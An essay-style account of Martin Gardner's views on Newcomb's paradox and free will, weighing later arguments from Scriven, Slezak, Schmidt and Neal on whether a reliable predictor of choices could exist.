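Gardner did not think the puzzle settles whether the future is completely determined. He did not believe in determinism, but he saw no logical inconsistency in it, with or without an omniscient God. His case against the predictor did not depend on free will, since contradictions can arise "whether human wills are involved or not". He thought the puzzle raises the problem of defining free choice, which he regarded as unanswerable.

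Gardner also suspected, as an aside he introduced with "by the way", that some events have causes so complex that nothing could forecast them before they happen, even under determinism. Such complexity would limit what anyone could calculate, but it involves no contradiction, so it plays no part in the proof.

The 1983 chapter is a long argument that nobody can solve the problem of free will. Gardner begins by rejecting what William James called soft determinism, the view that an act is free if nothing outside you forces it, even if causes inside you made it inevitable. He compares a clockwork tortoise that wanders by itself with a toy tortoise that a child pulls on a string. Nothing outside the clockwork tortoise moves it, but no one would say it has free will. He thinks soft determinists make the mistake of attributing free will to people on the same grounds.

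Chance does not make a decision free either. Gardner imagines a supersonic plane that drops a hydrogen bomb when a Geiger counter clicks. If quantum mechanics is right, the timing of the click is pure chance, so where the bomb falls and how history continues also depend on chance. Strict determinism would then fail for large events as well as for particles. But a decision that began with such a click would be no freer than one made by the randomizer of chapter 13.

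Gardner sided with Kant. He concluded that free will is real, but that human beings cannot understand how it can be neither fate nor chance and may not even know how to ask the question properly. This conclusion had been a great relief to him. In a note he complained that Nozick had spent almost a hundred pages of *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) on free will without finally reaching this conclusion.

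Gardner deliberately keeps the prediction paradoxes out of that discussion. He allows the determinist to imagine a superbeing who knows every law of nature and the complete state of your brain and surroundings, and can work out what you will do. But he stipulates that this being does not interact with you, because otherwise the paradoxes would return. He is interested in whether you could have decided differently with everything else in the world the same, and you can ask that about a past decision, when there is nothing left to predict.

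Gardner, a theist, faced a similar question about God, since chapter 13 had invited readers to picture the predictor as God. In the 1983 chapter he described two ways of reconciling God's knowledge with human freedom. God may be outside time and see the future as you see the present, or he may be within time and know only as much of the future as can be known. Gardner saw no inconsistency in either view and did not know which was right. His argument in the addendum is compatible with a God who knows what you will do, but not with one who predicts it and lets the prediction affect what you do.

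Gardner held much the same view of free will in 1997. In an interview that year, reprinted in *Martin Gardner 1914–2010* (Shermer, 2010), he called free will and time "ultimate mysteries" and again dismissed the idea of a roulette wheel in the brain. He was more cautious than in 1983 in one respect, saying that we have no idea whether free will exists. He also said that free will makes prediction in economics and psychology "extremely difficult", which is much weaker than impossible. The addendum's claim of impossibility rests on logic, not on his beliefs about free will.

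### The verdict and the question of 1973

In 1973, Gardner ended what became Chapter 13 by asking whether the paradox validates free will by ruling out the predictor. In the 1986 addendum he affirmed that the predictor is impossible, but he no longer suggested that this validates free will. His argument was also no longer specific to a person's choice, as the earlier question had been. It was supposed to follow from how predictions interact with events of any kind, including the lighting of a lamp.

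According to Gardner's note in the bibliography, Schlesinger held that the paradox also brings out "the reality of free will", so his answer to the 1973 question was a full yes. Gardner came to agree with him about the predictor and about taking both boxes. Gardner believed in free will too, but did not think the paradox could establish it.

The remarks Gardner sent Langan four years later were probably those in the addendum, since the bibliography that came with them matches the book's. Langan had sent him a proposed solution, and Gardner withheld comment on it until he had studied it further.

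The puzzle reappeared in two later anthologies. The first, *The Night Is Large* (1996), also included the chapter on free will. Shalizi's *The Philosophe from Tulsa* describes the book as a selection from six decades of Gardner's writing, with his own introductions and postscripts. Its Kirkus Reviews reviewer remarked that Gardner accepted the paradoxes of quantum mechanics but not Newcomb's, which fits his 1986 verdict. The second anthology, *The Colossal Book of Mathematics* (2001), contains 50 previously collected columns with updates, according to David Langford.

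## Does Gardner's argument show that the predictor cannot exist?

Gardner's argument does not show that the predictor cannot exist. The examples of the shoes and the green light show that some predictions defeat themselves, but Newcomb's predictor keeps his prediction hidden until you have chosen, so you can't learn it and then do the opposite. The two arguments about the boxes support conflicting choices, which is a problem for anyone who accepts both, but it doesn't make the situation impossible.

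### Predictions that defeat themselves

Scriven had already argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that a predictor can be defeated even if he keeps his prediction secret. He imagined a "contrapredictive" chooser, who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option he gets. The chooser has all the information the predictor uses and enough time to work out what follows from it.

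If the information implied that the chooser would turn his head left, he would work this out and turn it right. The information must therefore imply something false, or nothing about which way he will turn, so nobody can make a sound prediction from it. Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Learning more about the chooser doesn't help if he learns it too. Scriven concluded that psychologists could never predict everything other psychologists do. Like Gardner, he thought this was compatible with determinism, because the laws of nature might still explain the choice afterwards.

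David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including the results of the chooser's calculations, and the chooser has to duplicate the predictor's calculations. So the more one of them calculates, the more the other may need to. If they can't both have enough time, the proof does not rule out a predictor who can finish when the chooser can't.

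Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, avoid this difficulty by fixing the time of the prediction. One machine must predict a second machine's output by printing 0 or 1 on a slip of paper. The second machine reads the slip and later produces the other digit. The prediction is correct only if the digits match, so neither 0 nor 1 can be correct, even if the first machine has unlimited calculating power.

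An observer outside this universe could still predict everything in it from the laws and the initial conditions, because nothing inside depends on his prediction. But the first machine's prediction is one of the events that determine the outcome. Suppose the machine prints 0 whenever it can't find an answer. Everyone, including the machine, can then work out that the action will be 1, but if the machine printed 1, the action would be 0. Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven was wrong to conclude that the information does not imply the right answer. The information does imply it, but the machine cannot print that answer without making it false. This supports Gardner's explanation of the green light.

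Newcomb's predictor also needs P to equal A, but you do not see P before you act, so your action need not depend on it. His prediction can match your choice whether you take one box or two. You don't meet Scriven's conditions either, because you do not know what information the predictor used, and the prizes give you no general reason to defy him. Proving him wrong earns you $1,001,000 if he expected one box, but nothing if he expected two. Even the defiant Asimov announced that he would take both boxes, which would have made him easy to predict.

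Gardner's objection has more force if B2 is transparent, so that you can see whether it contains the million. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses a player who takes only B2 if he sees that it is empty, and both boxes if he sees the million. The predictor cannot be right about him, because he can tell from B2's contents what was predicted and then does the opposite. Other players remain predictable. For example, someone who takes only B2 when it is full and both boxes when it is empty makes either prediction come true.

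### Do the two arguments contradict each other?

Gardner's other argument for a contradiction relies on the conflict between the expected-utility and dominance arguments. Using his figure of 51 percent, suppose that 500 people take only B2, 500 take both boxes, and the predictor is right about 255 people in each group. The last column below shows what each player would have got by making the other choice with the same box contents.

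| Choice | Predictor | Players | Each takes home | Other choice, same boxes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B2 alone | Right | 255 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| B2 alone | Wrong | 245 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Right | 255 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | Wrong | 245 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

The one-boxers take home $255 million in all, an average of $510,000. The two-boxers take home $245.5 million, an average of $491,000. Yet in every row, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than B2 alone. With the same box contents, the one-boxers would have averaged $511,000 if they had all taken both boxes, and the two-boxers would have averaged $490,000 if they had all taken only B2.

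These figures are consistent. The one-boxers have the higher average because 255 of them found the million in B2, compared with 245 of the two-boxers. You could reproduce the whole table with 1,000 pairs of boxes. Such a record would not require skill, since someone who guessed by tossing a coin would get at least 510 of 1,000 choices right about 27 percent of the time. Gardner's predictor has to be better than a lucky guesser, but there is no contradiction in someone having a slight skill at judging people.

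The two camps can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which ones should guide your choice. Gardner asks how to maximise your reward, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because "maximise" is ambiguous too. It can mean making the choice that goes with the higher average reward, or getting as much as you can from the boxes in front of you.

Even if we insist on a single meaning, we can't tell from the contradiction whether to give up the predictor or one of the arguments. The table is a reason to keep the predictor and look for the fault in one of the arguments.

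The 91 eggs are therefore a poor comparison, because a predictor's good record is not mathematically impossible. An experiment that seemed to show 91 eggs filling 13 boxes of seven with one left over would have to be mistaken, since 13 times seven is 91. Gardner could still have judged fraud likely, as Black did, but not certain, and enough well-controlled trials should have changed his mind.

Wolpert and Benford thought the conflict arose because Newcomb's description of the game is incomplete. It can mean that the prediction and your choice are statistically related, in which case you should take only B2, or that they are independent, in which case you should take both boxes. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* accepts this solution. If it is correct, the two arguments are about different games, so Gardner's contradiction disappears and no one has to deny that the predictor exists.

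Neal objects that the independent version leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the puzzle. A two-boxer doesn't need to assume independence. In the table, one-boxers find the million more often than two-boxers do, but taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more in every row. Wolpert and Benford describe two different games, but people still disagree about the one Gardner presented.

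### Is the problem incoherent?

A better defence of Gardner would show that the boxes involve the same kind of self-reference as the green light. Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson came close to this in "Newcomb's Hidden Regress" (2003). They argued that the problem only seems to make sense, because you can't describe the choice without mentioning a prediction of it, and you can't describe the prediction without describing the choice again, without end. The full description would be infinitely long, and nobody could understand it. They compared the problem to the liar sentence, which they thought people wrongly take to be meaningful.

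But the predictor can describe your action without describing your whole situation. For example, he might predict whether your hand will touch B1 before noon. You will be thinking about his prediction when you decide, but he can be right about your hand without writing down all your thoughts.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thought that Maitzen and Wilson had noticed a symptom of a more familiar kind of circularity. He followed Richard Jeffrey, whose evidential decision theory the puzzle had seriously challenged. In a 2004 book, Jeffrey no longer regarded Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem. He compared it to Escher's staircase, on which you keep climbing and end up where you started.

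Slezak tried to locate the loop with two statements, "I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts" and "The demon predicts whatever I choose." Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose, which resembles the liar sentence. Slezak described the puzzle as a prisoner's dilemma that you play against yourself, with the predictor acting as a mirror, and he thought it had no right choice.

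The two statements do conflict, but the first describes Scriven's contrapredictive chooser, and Newcomb's player need not be one. A typical two-boxer takes both boxes whatever the predictor expects, and assumes that the predictor foresaw this. The conflict also depends on a predictor who is always right. The predictor in Slezak's own version of the puzzle is right 95 percent of the time, and Gardner thought that even 51 percent accuracy was impossible.

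Slezak has a stronger objection. Eells and others explained the predictor's success by supposing that an earlier state of your brain causes both the prediction and your choice. Slezak replies that if the predictor reads a state that comes before your decision, you might still decide differently, and if he has to read the decision itself, he can't do so in advance without backward causality. This is a good reason to expect such a predictor to make mistakes, but Newcomb's puzzle allows them, so the objection does not show that he is impossible.

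### Attempts to describe a working predictor

Gardner claimed that the predictor involves a contradiction, not just that he is unlikely, so a consistent story would refute the claim, however far-fetched. Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tried to provide one. In a deterministic world governed by classical physics, "dwarfs" far smaller than an atom track the particles in people's bodies, much as astronomers track planets, and can predict a person's actions up to 24 hours ahead. They leave a player a cheque for £1,000 and a second cheque, too small to see, for either £1 million or nothing.

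The dwarfs write the tiny cheque 24 hours before the player's time runs out. They can affect human-sized objects only by nudging particles, which takes at least 24 hours and one minute to produce a visible result. Schmidt used this delay to rule out causal loops, but it also prevents the dwarfs from disclosing their prediction to the player in time.

Schmidt recommends leaving the £1,000. He thinks that people in this world would come to see their choices as influencing what the dwarfs had written the day before, and he counts this as a kind of backward causality. Slezak replies that it only gives the impression of backward causality, which seems right. The dwarfs do not need backward causality, because they work from the state of the world before the choice.

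The physics is less secure. Schmidt says that sufficiently accurate local measurements would make any event predictable in a world of Newtonian particles, but he admits he has not proved that creatures could measure and calculate well enough without disturbing the player in the meantime. His story is a plausible sketch that lacks a proof about particles rather than an answer to the liar paradox.

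Slezak proposed his own laboratory version, although he thought the problem was incoherent. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, and a computer could use that signal to fill B2 or leave it empty. Neal, commenting on a later version of the idea, calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. The puzzle is supposed to give you time to think after the prediction.

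Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, published a more practical proposal in August 2026. His predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It then estimates how many people in each category would take one box, and bases its predictions on that. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people are in a category where 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent are in a category where 55 percent take one box.

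A predictor who always guesses the majority choice in a person's category correctly predicts 73.3 percent of the one-boxers and 89.4 percent of the two-boxers. He can make both rates 77 percent by predicting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9 percent of the people in the larger one. An example with three categories reaches 70.7 percent, and Neal uses 70 percent in most of his later calculations. These cases are hypothetical, and Neal has not built a predictor.

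The figures for Gardner's readers and for decision theorists suggest that beating 51 percent might be easy. A predictor could expect every reader to take one box and every decision theorist to take two. With equal numbers from each group, leaving out anyone who chose neither option, this method would correctly predict 76 percent of the one-boxers and 73 percent of the two-boxers if they all acted as they said they would.

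Neal also discusses a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who told 40 people that a program from M.I.T. had predicted their choices. There was no such program, so Gardner's suspicion of a hoax would have been correct. But Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule, based on people's earlier answers, would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. This probably overstates how well the rule would work on new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 sets of answers.

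People may act differently with real money at stake, so Neal's predictor would have to test them in what they believed was the real game. He would also have to tell them his accuracy before he knew it himself. If he could not predict their choices that accurately, he would try again with new people and a lower figure, until he found one that remained true when people believed it. Neal admits that there might be no such figure above the 0.5005 threshold, but thinks this unlikely.

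Your knowledge of yourself could also undermine the puzzle. If you know your category and how often the predictor predicts one-boxing for it, your choice gives you no further evidence about B2, and the evidential argument for taking one box no longer works. Neal shows that you can still reasonably trust the predictor's overall accuracy if you don't know your category and have no other evidence about it. Other private knowledge may weaken that trust, so Neal does not claim that every player would face a true Newcomb problem.

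Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor works this way, because doing so pays $1,000 more however your background has influenced your choice and his prediction. Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, denies that this settles the matter. Before you know what connects your choice with the prediction, your choice is still evidence about what is in B2, and Ahmed thinks it can be rational to choose differently before and after you find out. They disagree about how to choose even though nothing about the predictor is mysterious.

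Neal's verdict changes for a predictor who is nearly always right. He thinks such accuracy would require a detailed simulation of your thoughts, and he assumes the simulation would be conscious. You then couldn't tell whether you were the real player or the simulated one. Taking only B2 loses you $1,000 if you are real, but it puts $1 million in B2 for the real player if you are simulated. If each possibility has a probability of one half and you would care about the real player's winnings either way, one-boxing is better by $499,500 on average, even under causal decision theory.

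You might object that this changes the puzzle, because the simulated player chooses before the predictor has filled B2. Neal accepts this as a possible reading, and says it makes a nearly perfect predictor impossible. He also doubts that anyone could simulate a person so accurately, since quantum physics rules out an exact copy and a small error might change the decision. Gardner may therefore have been right not to believe in a nearly infallible predictor of human choices, but the obstacles Neal describes are physical and do not apply to a predictor that is right 51 percent of the time.

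They do not apply to every kind of player either. Neal points out that if the player were a program on an ordinary digital computer, the predictor could predict its choice perfectly by first running a copy in an identical artificial environment. He sets this case aside because the standard puzzle is about people. But Gardner meant his argument to hold whether or not human wills were involved, so a predictable program is a counterexample to it.
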